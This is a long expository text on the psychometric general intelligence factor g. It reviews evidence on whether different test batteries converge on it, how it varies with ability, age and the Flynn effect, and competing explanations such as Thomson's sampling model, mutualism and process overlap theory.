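The American psychologist J. P. Guilford made the most determined attempt to do without g. In the 1950s and 1960s he classified mental tasks by the operation they require, the material they use and the kind of answer they call for, which gave 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 separate abilities. As evidence that these abilities were independent, he cited some 48,000 correlations between tests, nearly a fifth of which lay between −0.10 and 0.10.

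Many of the people he tested were military trainees, whom the armed forces had already selected partly by mental tests. This range restriction can bring modest correlations close to zero. Suppose two tests each load 0.5 on g in the general population, so that they correlate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and suppose selection halves the variance of g among the trainees. The part that the tests share falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the variance of each test falls from 1 to 0.875. The correlation among trainees is then

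0.125 / 0.875 = 0.14

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.25 in the general population, chance would put their correlation below 0.10 in about a quarter of samples of 200 people.

Jensen observes that zero and negative correlations become rarer as samples grow and as the range of ability widens. That would not happen if many abilities were truly unrelated, because two unrelated tests would give a negative correlation half the time, however many people took them.

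Guilford's results show that some pairs of tests correlate very weakly, especially when one test requires many original ideas rather than one right answer. Around 1980 he accepted that the abilities in his model correlated strongly enough to form broader factors, but he did not accept g.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several relatively independent intelligences. He eventually listed eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic. He based this mainly on evidence from brain injuries, prodigies and the skills that different cultures value, and did not publish a set of tests.

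In *Beyond g* (2006), the Canadian psychologist Beth Visser and two colleagues assembled a battery with two tests for each of Howard Gardner's eight intelligences. They gave it to 200 adults and found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests had substantial loadings on it. Tests of the other abilities, especially the bodily ones, had lower loadings.

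Gardner replied that the tests relied too much on language and logic to measure the separate intelligences. That may be partly true, since nearly any test with instructions and right answers relies on both. But unless someone produces better tests, no correlations support his claim that the intelligences are independent, and the results of existing tests are mostly evidence against it. Bodily skill is his strongest case for an independent intelligence, but many psychologists would not call it a mental ability.

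### Faces and tones

Some tasks that are clearly mental correlate only weakly with the rest. One example is recognising faces, which some researchers had claimed has no meaningful connection with intelligence. Walker, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities*, combined the available studies. After correcting for measurement error, they found that intelligence correlated 0.42 with perceiving faces (2,528 people), 0.26 with remembering them (9,062 people) and 0.20 with detecting them (407 people). Studies that measured intelligence better tended to find a stronger link with face memory.

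A corrected correlation of 0.26 means that intelligence and face memory share about 7% of their variance, so someone with a high IQ may well be poor at remembering faces. Walker and colleagues treat face processing, like reading comprehension, as a narrow ability within the CHC model that is related to intelligence but distinct from it.

The evidence on the senses is less consistent. Spearman changed his mind about how strongly g is related to pitch discrimination. The near-zero correlation between pitch and light discrimination at the village school comes from only 24 children, so it is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.4.

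Weak correlations like these are a problem only for the strict claim that all mental tasks have a lot in common. A general factor with low loadings on some tasks would produce them. Psychologists have to avoid calling a task non-mental just because it correlates weakly with others, since that would make the positive manifold true by definition.

### Typical sizes

The average correlation between two tests in a varied battery is often about 0.4. The table gives the figures, including averages calculated from the correlations for Spearman's boys and the Scottish battery.

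| Data | Tests | Average correlation | Range | Share of variance for the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's preparatory school | 6 | .61 | .40 to .83 | 63% (one-factor model) |
| Scottish Wechsler sample | 11 | .42 | .14 to .72 | 43% (one-factor model), 48% (first component) |
| Erceg and colleagues | 62 | .41 | – | 45% (first component) |
| Warne and Burningham, 97 samples | 4 or more | – | – | 46% on average (first factor) |
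| Wechsler norm samples (Jensen) | 12 | – | – | 30% (hierarchical model), 37% (first principal factor) |

Spearman's average is high partly because four of his six measures were school subjects. Researchers calculate these shares in different ways, so they are not strictly comparable. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60% as typical, a little higher than most of these figures. The share also varies a good deal between samples. If the 97 non-Western samples follow a bell curve, about a third of them have a first factor that explains less than 33% of the variance or more than 59%.

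Single questions correlate with each other much less than whole tests do, because one answer depends heavily on luck and specific knowledge. Jensen uses 0.10 as an illustrative average correlation among a hundred questions picked at random, and calls a correlation of 0.52 between two questions unusually large.

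## Whether different tests find the same general factor, and for whom it is weaker

Any battery of positively correlated tests gives a general factor, but two batteries need not give the same one. Word puzzles and block puzzles, for example, might rank people quite differently. If g belongs to people and not to a particular set of tests, the factors from unrelated batteries should agree almost perfectly. John Horn doubted that they would. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) reports that he called the general factor a hodgepodge of distinct abilities.

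Some early evidence against Horn was weaker than it looked. In 1991 Ree and Earles calculated g scores from one set of tests by 14 methods and found that the scores correlated between 0.93 and 0.999. This result was nearly inevitable, because the statistician Samuel Wilks had shown in 1938 that when many tests all correlate positively, any two weighted sums of them with positive weights will correlate close to 1. Checking whether different tests find the same g requires two batteries with different tests in them.

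### Three batteries, one group of people

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, made that check with 436 adults from the Minnesota study of twins reared apart, whose data Major later used. During a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries that different teams had developed:

- The Comprehensive Ability Battery (14 tests) leans towards reasoning and word knowledge.
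- The Hawaii Battery (17 tests) leans towards spatial tasks and visual patterns. It includes Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes a sequence, and four tests that the Minnesota team added.
- The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (11 tests) is more evenly balanced, and people mostly answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

No task appeared in more than one battery. The researchers first identified the broad abilities within each battery, finding five in each of two batteries and three in the other. They then extracted a g factor from each battery's broad abilities and let the three g factors correlate freely. The correlations were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with a single g for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as one with three.

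Despite its title, *Just one g* also supports the existence of abilities other than g, because a model with g but no broad abilities fitted much worse. Johnson and colleagues suggest that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They add that the rest is not just noise, because specific abilities also correlated across test batteries.

The study also put the 42 tests on the same scale. A task about relationships in a family tree had the highest loading on g, 0.85, followed by the three vocabulary tests at 0.81 or 0.82. Raven's matrices, which many psychologists regard as the best single measure of g, loaded only 0.67, although the Minnesota team used a modified version.

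These adults' IQs had a standard deviation of 19.8, compared with 15 in the general population. A wider spread of ability raises correlations, so a replication with a narrower sample was useful.

### Five batteries and one exception

*Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) used data from 500 Dutch seamen of similar age, with a somewhat restricted range of ability. The seamen had taken five batteries of 4 to 13 tests each. Many of the tests measured perception or dexterity, and few were verbal.

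Five test batteries give ten correlations between their g factors. The six without the Cattell Culture Fair Test were all 0.95 or higher. The four with it averaged 0.85. One of them was also at least 0.95, and the other three averaged about 0.8, with a low of 0.77.

The Culture Fair Test consists of just four reasoning tasks, all of them similar puzzles with abstract figures. What such tasks share is partly g and partly a knack for that kind of puzzle, and a factor analysis of those four tasks alone cannot separate the two. Suppose each task loads 0.6 on g and 0.35 on the narrower ability. The factor from this battery would then correlate with g at

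0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.35²) = 0.86

which is close to the average that Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard found. In a varied battery the narrower abilities differ from test to test and largely cancel out. Carroll made the general point when he wrote that a higher-order factor is "'colored' or 'flavored' by its ingredients". The Dutch results suggest that the flavour is strong in a small, uniform battery and faint in a large, mixed one.

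A test's g loading tends to stay similar when the other tests in the battery change. In 1987 Robert Thorndike inserted 17 tests, one at a time, into six batteries of eight tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to select aircrew. The correlations between the 17 loadings from one battery and those from another ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median above 0.8. Floyd and colleagues did something similar with 1,409 American adults and 95 batteries of two to eight tests. A test's loading depended mostly on the test itself, but the choice of the other tests mattered more in smaller batteries.

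Results for children are nearly as strong. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* covers five samples of 83 to 200 young people who took at least two of six intelligence tests. Three of the correlations between the general factors from different tests exceeded 0.95, and the other two were 0.89 and 0.92.

Altogether this is good evidence against Horn's objection, at least for varied batteries. It shows that they converge on one dimension, but not that the dimension has a single cause.

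### Why one person's IQ scores still differ

A child can get different IQs on two tests even if the tests' g factors correlate 0.99. That correlation is between factors after the model has removed measurement error and specific abilities, both of which affect a child's IQ score.

Suppose two batteries measure exactly the same g, and each IQ correlates 0.92 with it, as the total score did in the Scottish battery. If the two IQs share nothing else, they correlate 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85. The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of

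15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.85)) = 8.2 points

and an average size of about 6.6 points. More than one person in five would get scores over 10 points apart. Of the people who reach 130 on one test, a common threshold for giftedness, only about half would reach it on the other.

Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, measured such gaps in the norm samples of three German-language batteries, a total of 5,560 people. They compared each person's IQ from a longer set of subtests with their IQ from a shorter set in the same battery. The second-to-last column of this table gives the average gap expected from the correlation alone, calculated as above.

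| Battery | Subtests compared | Correlation | Average gap, observed | Average gap, implied | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Development Scales–2 | 14 and 7 | .95 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Intelligence and Development Scales–2 | 7 and 2 | .82 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 39 |
| Intelligence and Development Scales–2 | 14 and 2 | .77 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 37 |
| Stanford–Binet 5 | 10 and 2 | .76 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 38 |
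| Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales | 4 and 2 | .93 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 20 |

The observed gaps in individuals' scores nearly match the gaps that correlations of this size imply, so they need no special explanation. If anything, the comparison overstates how well the scores agree, because the short scores reuse subtests from the long ones and each person was in the same mood with the same examiner for both.

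Part of the gap comes from differences in what the tests cover. The short Stanford–Binet covers only reasoning and knowledge, while the full version adds number, spatial and memory tasks. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlation between these two scores only from 0.76 to 0.77. In the Reynolds scales, where both versions cover the same two abilities, the correction raised the correlation from 0.93 to 0.99.

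Test manuals give a confidence interval around each IQ to show measurement error. The interval is usually based on internal consistency, which is how well the parts of a test agree on a single occasion. In the worst of the five comparisons, the two intervals did not overlap for about 40% of people. When Grieder and colleagues used wider intervals, based on how well scores agree when people retake the test a few weeks later, the intervals overlapped for at least 94% of people in every comparison.

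It is also common for a person's scores to differ between tests. Hagmann-von Arx, Lemola and Grob (2016), in *Does IQ = IQ?*, found that children's scores on several tests correlated strongly, but 12% to 38% of the children scored significantly differently from one test to another. These gaps did not depend on which tests were compared and came mostly from unexplained error.

### Ability differentiation

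In 1927 Spearman proposed that g is weaker among more able people, meaning that their abilities correlate less strongly with one another. This idea is now known as ability differentiation or Spearman's law of diminishing returns. As Tucker-Drob and Salthouse (2008) describe his reasoning, people of low ability lack some general resource, which limits them on almost every task. More able people have enough of it, so their results depend more on their particular strengths.

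It is hard to test whether the general factor is weaker among more able people. The obvious method is to split a sample into high and low scorers and compare the correlations between tests, but selecting people by score narrows the range in each group and lowers the correlations in both. Easy tests are another problem, because if most able people get nearly every question right, their scores bunch at the top and correlate weakly with other scores, however closely their abilities are related.

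Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, call the earlier evidence inconclusive. They analysed the German norm samples of the Wechsler tests, which cover 4,129 people aged 2 to 89. They used nonlinear factor analysis, which lets the link between a subtest and g change gradually with ability and age, instead of splitting people into groups. They then combined the results in a meta-analysis.

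Petrova (2026), in *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, reports that researchers found ability differentiation at every age. The effect was fairly stable in childhood, grew sharply from the middle teens to the late twenties and became more moderate later in life.

How much a weaker g factor affects an IQ score depends on how many tests the score combines. If ten tests each loaded 0.7 on g among less able people and 0.5 among more able people, any two of them would correlate 0.49 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The total score would still correlate 0.95 with g in the first group and 0.88 in the second, because adding up ten tests cancels much of what is specific to each. A high scorer's total is therefore mostly a measure of g, but it predicts that person's performance on any one kind of task less well than a low scorer's total does.

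Grieder and colleagues found that the gap between a person's two IQs tended to grow with IQ in most of their comparisons, and that the lowest internal consistencies all came from groups with IQs above 115.

### Age differentiation

A second hypothesis, in its classic form, is that abilities are closely linked in young children, become less closely linked as children grow up, and become closely linked again in old age, a last stage called dedifferentiation. *Transformations in the Couplings Among Intellectual Abilities and Constituent Cognitive Processes* gives one explanation, that the brain's growth in childhood and decline in old age put a common limit on many abilities.

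The pattern that Breit and colleagues found is more complicated:

| Age | Strength of g |
|---|---|
| Early childhood to the first school years | Weakens |
| About 8 to early adulthood | Strengthens |
| The thirties to about 60 | Weakens |
| Late adulthood | Hints of strengthening |

The first and last rows are consistent with the classic hypothesis. The second contradicts it, because the hypothesis predicts that abilities separate as children grow up. Tucker-Drob and Salthouse found no evidence that abilities become more closely related as adults age. This finding fits the third row, and is hard to reconcile with the fourth only if the late-life strengthening is large.

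The age findings are less certain than the ability findings. Norm samples consist of different people at each age, so 80-year-olds also differ from 20-year-olds in schooling and in the world they grew up in. All participants were German. The Wechsler tests also do not cover hearing-based tasks or the speed of retrieving words and ideas, so another battery might produce a different age curve.

### The Flynn effect

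IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) cites average gains per decade of three points for full-scale IQ, three to four for fluid ability and two for crystallized ability. Proposed causes include better nutrition, health care and schooling.

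Resetting the average to 100 whenever a test is revised hides the trend. Researchers can uncover it by giving the same people an old and a new version, in which case the old one yields higher scores, or by giving the same test to successive generations. The Minnesota twin sample's average IQ of 118.5, for example, was based on norms published in 1955, but the testing took place between 1979 and 2000. At three points a decade, the outdated norms account for about 7 to 13 of those points.

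Since the 1980s the gains have slowed, and in some countries scores have fallen. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that figural reasoning among German students dropped by about five IQ points a decade between 2012 and 2022. French adults also scored lower on the Wechsler test in 2009 than in 1999, but a reanalysis attributed the drop to questions that worked differently for the two groups rather than to a decline in ability.

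Scores can rise without any change in the strength of g. If everyone gained five points on every test, the average would rise and every correlation would stay the same. Whether the gains look like a rise in g is a separate question. If they did, a subtest that loads 0.8 on g should gain twice as much as one that loads 0.4.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, tested this with 1,187 children from Louisville, Kentucky, followed between 1957 and 1999. IQs rose by about three points a decade, but the gains on 8 of the 11 subtests were out of proportion to their g loadings. Scores on picture and block tasks tended to rise more than their loadings predicted, and scores on verbal tasks rose less. Vocabulary scores, normally one of the best measures of g, did not rise significantly. The researchers argue that g is only one way to summarise intelligence, and that people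 can become more able without all their abilities rising together.

### A weaker general factor in Vienna

In *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, Oberleiter, Fries and colleagues (2024) at the University of Vienna examined whether g has weakened. They compared two German-speaking samples, 1,267 people in all, one tested in 2005 and the other in 2024 on the same six subtests. Scores rose on all six, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, or roughly 3 to 19 IQ points. The strength of g, which they measured by the R² of a one-factor model, fell by 0.037 to 0.066.

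The researchers suggest that people have become more specialised. They compare the population to a decathlete who trains only for the high jump. The athlete's total score rises at first, but results in one event predict results in the others less well. If specialisation goes far enough, the total may fall, which would explain why the Flynn effect has stalled in some places.

This calls for caution because the decline was small, and the Vienna data cannot show that a weaker g lowers scores, since every score went up. The largest gains were at the bottom of the distribution, so scores moved closer together, and a narrower range lowers correlations even if nobody has specialised.

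Other comparisons give mixed results:

| Study | People | Period | Change in the strength of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberleiter, Fries and colleagues | 1,267 German speakers | 2005 to 2024 | Weaker |
| Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* | 1,392 Austrians aged 14 to 85 | 2005 to 2018 | Slightly weaker, not statistically significant |
| Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues | 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers | 1992 to 2016 | No systematic change |
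| Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig (2026), in *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* | 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries | 2005 to 2022 | Somewhat stronger, varying by country |

The first two studies are not independent, since they used the same test and the same 2005 norm group, which did not fully match the population in age and sex. In the second, R² fell from 0.908 to 0.892. These values are about double the 40 to 50% of variance that g usually explains in a battery, so they must be a different quantity. The pilots were a small, highly selected group, and a change would be hard to detect among them. The largest study used a few short tasks, such as recalling ten words and naming animals for a minute, so its general factor may not closely match the one from a full battery. A weakening of g in Austria is plausible, but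 there is no good evidence yet of a general trend.

### Using a single score

These results are mostly reassuring for research on groups, because studies that use different batteries of varied tests should reach much the same conclusions about g, and errors in individual scores tend to average out.

The choice of subtests can matter for decisions about one person, especially near a cut-off. Grieder and colleagues sorted people into bands such as "average" (85 to 115) and "above average" (116 to 130), using two IQs based on different selections of subtests. Depending on the comparison, 70% to 88% of people fell in the same band on both IQs. Breit and colleagues recommend margins of error that vary with age and ability, which would be wider for high scorers. A school choosing pupils for an advanced mathematics course would do well to consider their mathematical reasoning scores as well as the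 total.

The age of a test's norms can matter as much as the choice of test. An IQ of about 70 is a common threshold for diagnosing intellectual disability. If average scores rise three points a decade, a person who scores 74 on norms that are 20 years old would score about 68 on new ones. In the United States, that difference can affect whether a court may sentence someone to death.

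## Competing explanations of the positive correlations

Different test batteries yield much the same general factor, but that agreement does not show what produces the factor. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations. A single cause might affect performance on every test. Tests might draw on overlapping sets of many small mental elements. Abilities might help one another grow. Or a few executive processes, which people use to direct attention and keep a goal in mind, might limit performance on every kind of task. Any of the four can make every correlation between tests positive.

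### A common cause

In 1927 Spearman compared g to a mental energy that flows through the whole brain, and specific abilities to the engines it drives. A person with plenty of energy would do fairly well at everything, and a good engine for music would add something extra in music. Jensen thought the cause might be the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. He reasoned that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and only briefly, so someone whose brain works faster can finish more steps before losing track, which helps with almost any mental task.

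In the one-factor model, tests correlate because a single cause, g, affects them all. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on g, they correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model also gives a way to judge whether a candidate such as mental speed is that cause. If speed correlates r with g and affects the tests only through g, it accounts for r² of each correlation between them. With r = 0.5, speed would explain 0.12 of the 0.48. To be the whole cause, it would have to correlate close to 1 with g after correction for measurement error.

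The best argument for a common cause is that scores on tests with nothing obvious in common are correlated. Tredoux cites vocabulary and Raven's matrices, which both load heavily on g, although one tests words people learned years ago and the other uses abstract figures they have never seen. The psychologist Hans Eysenck (1987) pointed to studies of reaction times and of the brain's electrical responses as measures of intelligence. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes almost no knowledge or reasoning, so it is hard to see why people's speed at it should correlate with IQ unless something basic affects both.

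The main difficulty is that nobody has identified the cause of g. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) list candidates including processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. They agree that these matter for intelligence, but note that researchers do not generally accept any of them as the single cause of g. They also complain that theories of g barely address how intelligence develops, and point out that the subject index of Jensen's *The g Factor* has no entries for age or development.

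### Thomson's sampling model

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's evidence did not require a common cause. Each die stood for a mental element, and a boy's score on a test was the total of that test's dice. Ten imaginary tests used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each and the other 36 towards two to five tests each, so there was no general factor common to all ten tests.

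The correlation between two of these tests depends on how many dice they share. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They then applied the check that Spearman used at the time, which measured how closely the columns of a correlation table matched. The result should be 1 if there is a general factor, and it was 1.04. Thomson also calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to distinguish his table from one with a real general factor.

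Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. Thomson agreed that they were not random, but replied that Spearman's tests would still have mistaken them for a general factor. In later versions he let chance decide which elements each test used, and this led to a simple formula. Suppose the mind has N independent elements, and people differ equally on each. Test A uses a random fraction p of them, and test B a random fraction q. On average the two tests share pqN elements. The covariance of the scores, which is the correlation before standardising, is proportional to the number of shared elements, and each test's variance is proportional to the number it uses. So

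correlation between A and B = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 elements, p = 0.64 and q = 0.36, test A uses 640 elements, test B uses 360, and they share about 230. The correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, the same as a common cause with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 would give. For every test, the square root of the fraction plays the role of the loading, so the tetrad differences are also zero. The actual overlap would vary by chance, but typically by only about seven elements, which changes the correlation by 0.015.

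In the sampling model, g is the total of all a person's mental elements, and a test that uses a fraction p of them correlates √p with that total. A squared loading of 0.64 therefore means that the test uses 64% of the elements, rather than that one ability causes 64% of the differences in scores. Two tests from different batteries share as many elements as two tests from the same battery, so the model also explains why the g factors of separate batteries correlate at nearly 1.

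In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi repeated Thomson's demonstration on a computer, using 2,766 independent abilities to produce what looked like one factor. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, developed a modern version of the model and concluded that it could compete with Spearman's on equal terms. The best argument for the bonds model is that overlap between tests seems unavoidable, since any test people can take involves understanding instructions, paying attention and remembering what to do.

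Jensen and Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although such tests should use few elements. They also noted that searching a display and searching one's memory correlate highly, although the tasks seem unrelated, but repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is odd if most abilities share elements. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that these observations are robust.

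The main difficulty with sampling theory is that nobody can independently count the elements a test uses. If a narrow test has a high g loading, a defender of the theory can always reply that it must use more of the mind than it seems to. Jensen thought the theory too vague to refute directly. Tredoux adds that the elements amount to small pieces of general ability, because any of them can help on any test, and that Thomson never explained how the mind would organise them to solve a problem with several steps. Spearman was wrong to object that the model left no room for differences between people, because, as *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) points out, it does not require everyone to have the same number of elements.

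### Mutualism

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues took their explanation, called mutualism, from ecology. Suppose a survey found that lakes with clean water also had more plants and more kinds of fish. Clean water, plants and fish can each help the others, so an ecologist would not need to look for a hidden "lake factor". In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient.

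The growth of each mental process follows an equation that ecologists use for populations:

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the current level of process i, a<sub>i</sub> is its growth rate, and K<sub>i</sub> is its capacity, the level it would reach alone. M<sub>ij</sub> is how much process j helps process i. The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at the capacity. The second part adds the help from other processes. People differ in their capacities and growth rates, but the values of M are the same for everyone.

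Growth stops when each process has reached its own capacity plus the help it receives. With two processes that each add c times the other's level, that means

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

Solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂) / (1 − c²) and x₂ = (K₂ + cK₁) / (1 − c²)

Both final levels now depend on both capacities. If the capacities are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the variance of each level is proportional to 1 + c² and their covariance to 2c, so

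correlation = 2c / (1 + c²)

With c = 0.25, the correlation is 0.5 / 1.0625 = 0.47. Suppose one child has a capacity of 12 for vocabulary and 8 for reasoning, and another has 8 for both. The first child ends up at 14.9 for vocabulary and 11.7 for reasoning, and the second at 10.7 for both. The first child reasons better despite having the same capacity for reasoning, because a larger vocabulary raised that child's reasoning. The value of c must be below 1, or the two processes would keep raising each other without limit.

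In the main simulation, each of 1,000 simulated people had 16 processes, with uncorrelated capacities and every link between processes set at 0.05. Two processes linked that weakly would correlate only 0.10 on their own, but the 16 correlated about 0.5 with one another and fitted a one-factor model well. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when about a fifth of the links were negative. When links were stronger within groups of four processes than between groups, the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them, as real test batteries do.

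No single quantity in this model is g. One simulated person scores high because of exceptional memory processes, another because of exceptional language processes, and a third because none of their processes are weak.

The best argument for mutualism is that it describes how abilities develop. Tests given in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, and prediction improves through childhood. The model reproduces this pattern because a person's final level does not depend on their starting level or growth rate. But prediction improved in the same way when the researchers gave the same growth equation correlated capacities and no mutual help between abilities, which amounts to a common cause. The pattern therefore supports the growth equation more than mutualism.

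The main difficulty is the strength of the links. Practising one skill usually improves only similar skills. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues reply that weak links are enough. Each link in their simulation is weak, but the combined effect is large. A process with a capacity of 3 ends up at about 12, so three-quarters of its final level comes from the other 15 processes.

### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they draw on the same processes, but they do not think the overlap is random. Most tests draw on executive processes, such as ignoring distractions and updating the information held in mind. Verbal tests also draw on verbal processes, and spatial tests on spatial ones.

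As *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains, a person can make up for a weak process within a domain, for example by using a large vocabulary to compensate for slow reading. Nothing can make up for a weak executive process. A simplified version of the mathematics multiplies two chances:

chance of solving an item = chance of meeting its executive demands × chance of meeting its verbal or spatial demands

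Suppose someone has a 30% chance of meeting the executive demands of a verbal problem and a 90% chance of meeting its verbal demands. The chance of solving it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 30%, but raising the executive chance to 80% would raise it to 72%. The person's chance of solving a spatial problem with similar executive demands is also at most 30%, however good their spatial skill. People with weak executive processes therefore do badly on very different tests.

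An executive bottleneck fits two findings about g. Fluid reasoning tests make heavy executive demands, which would explain why they load highly on g. The bottleneck also affects less able people most, which would explain why their abilities correlate more strongly than those of more able people. For example, someone with a 95% chance of meeting a test's executive demands succeeds or fails mostly because of verbal or spatial skill.

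The best argument for the theory is that it connects g with processes that psychologists can study in the laboratory. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, an experimental study, found that people did worse on a hard version of Raven's matrices when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied only their memory for sounds or images. This shows that people need executive control to solve the puzzles, but not that differences in executive control explain why some people solve more of them. The main difficulty is that the theory does not list the executive processes involved. Some tasks that require people to combine several pieces of information predict fluid ability much better than the usual tests of executive control.

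### A cause or an index

These accounts disagree about what kind of variable g is. A reflective variable causes the measurements used to estimate it, as the temperature of a room makes the readings of ten thermometers rise and fall together. A formative variable, such as a price index, is calculated from the measurements and does not cause them.

In Spearman's energy and Jensen's neural speed explanations, g is reflective, meaning that it causes test performance. In mutualism and process overlap theory, g is formative, or, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts it, a result of test performance. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism is right, searching for g in the genes or the brain is useless. That conclusion applies to a search for a single thing that is g, but genes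 and brain differences could still affect the separate capacities, and therefore g as an index of them.

A formative g need not be an arbitrary total. The makers of a price index choose which prices to include, and those prices need not affect one another. In mutualism, the abilities do affect one another, so an improvement in one would gradually raise others, and g with them. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes networks of this kind as a middle ground because they explain the correlations without treating g as a cause.

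### Gould's objection

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. The same correlations can be described equally well by different sets of factors. Thurstone's set divides the variance that Spearman gave to g among verbal, spatial and other abilities, leaving no general factor. Gould argued that g cannot be a thing in the head if it disappears when a researcher chooses different factors. He added that positive correlations would also appear if some children had a better upbringing that helped them with everything.

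Defenders of g reply that Thurstone's factors correlated with one another, so a general factor still appeared at a higher level of the analysis. Jensen answered the charge that g treats an abstraction as a real thing by arguing that every science proposes unseen things, such as gravitation and Mendel's genes, to explain what people see. Tredoux argues that the same charge applies to Thomson's theory, which treats many small elements as real things instead of one.

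Gould was right that factor analysis cannot show that g is a real thing, as Thomson had already demonstrated with dice. But g could still be real, and Thomson himself called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". Jensen's comparison of g with genes is fair if g is treated as a hypothesis, though biologists went on to find the genes. In 1950 Thomson wrote that he would have no quarrel with supporters of factors if they accepted that factors were only statistical coefficients, like an average or a cost-of-living index, but he dropped this offer from the next edition of his book.

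### Where the predictions differ

The four accounts differ most clearly over what happens when one ability improves, and over where the correlations should be strongest.

| Account | What g is | If one ability improves | Where correlations should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A property that affects every test | Others do not, unless g itself has changed | Between tests that depend most on the cause |
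| Sampling | The total of many independent elements | Tests that use the same elements improve too | Between tests that use the most elements |
| Mutualism | An index of abilities that helped each other grow | Linked abilities gradually improve | After abilities have had time to interact |
| Process overlap | An index of shared executive demands | Many others do if the improvement is in an executive process | Among less able people, and on tests with heavy executive demands |

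Experiments on training and schooling bear on the third column. Most published tests use correlations instead, which do little to test the sampling explanation. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests plotting people's scores on three tests against each other. If one factor explained everything except chance errors, the error-free scores would all lie along a single line, whereas Thomson's elements would scatter them in every direction. But Spearman's specific abilities would scatter them too, so this test could at most rule out a version of g without specific abilities, which few people defend.

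Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues describe two tests of mutualism by the Australian psychologist Gilles Gignac. In one, he argued that if abilities become correlated by helping each other, the correlations should be weak in young children and grow, but he found that the strength of g was stable from about age three. Stronger links between processes might explain this, because in the 2006 simulations, links of 0.065 instead of 0.05 made the correlations form very early and then stay stable. However, in a model with 16 processes, links of 0.065 make the final correlations about 0.99, far above the roughly 0.4 that researchers find in real test batteries. This simple version of mutualism can match Gignac's stable g or the usual size of the correlations, but cannot easily match both.

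Gignac's result may not hold either. In the German Wechsler samples, g weakened until about age eight and then strengthened, and only the later strengthening fits mutualism.

Gignac also argued that direct influences between abilities should make some pairs correlate more strongly than g alone predicts, and he found no such excess in several data sets. Van der Maas and Kan replied that direct influences need not produce an excess, because a network in which every link has the same strength gives exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

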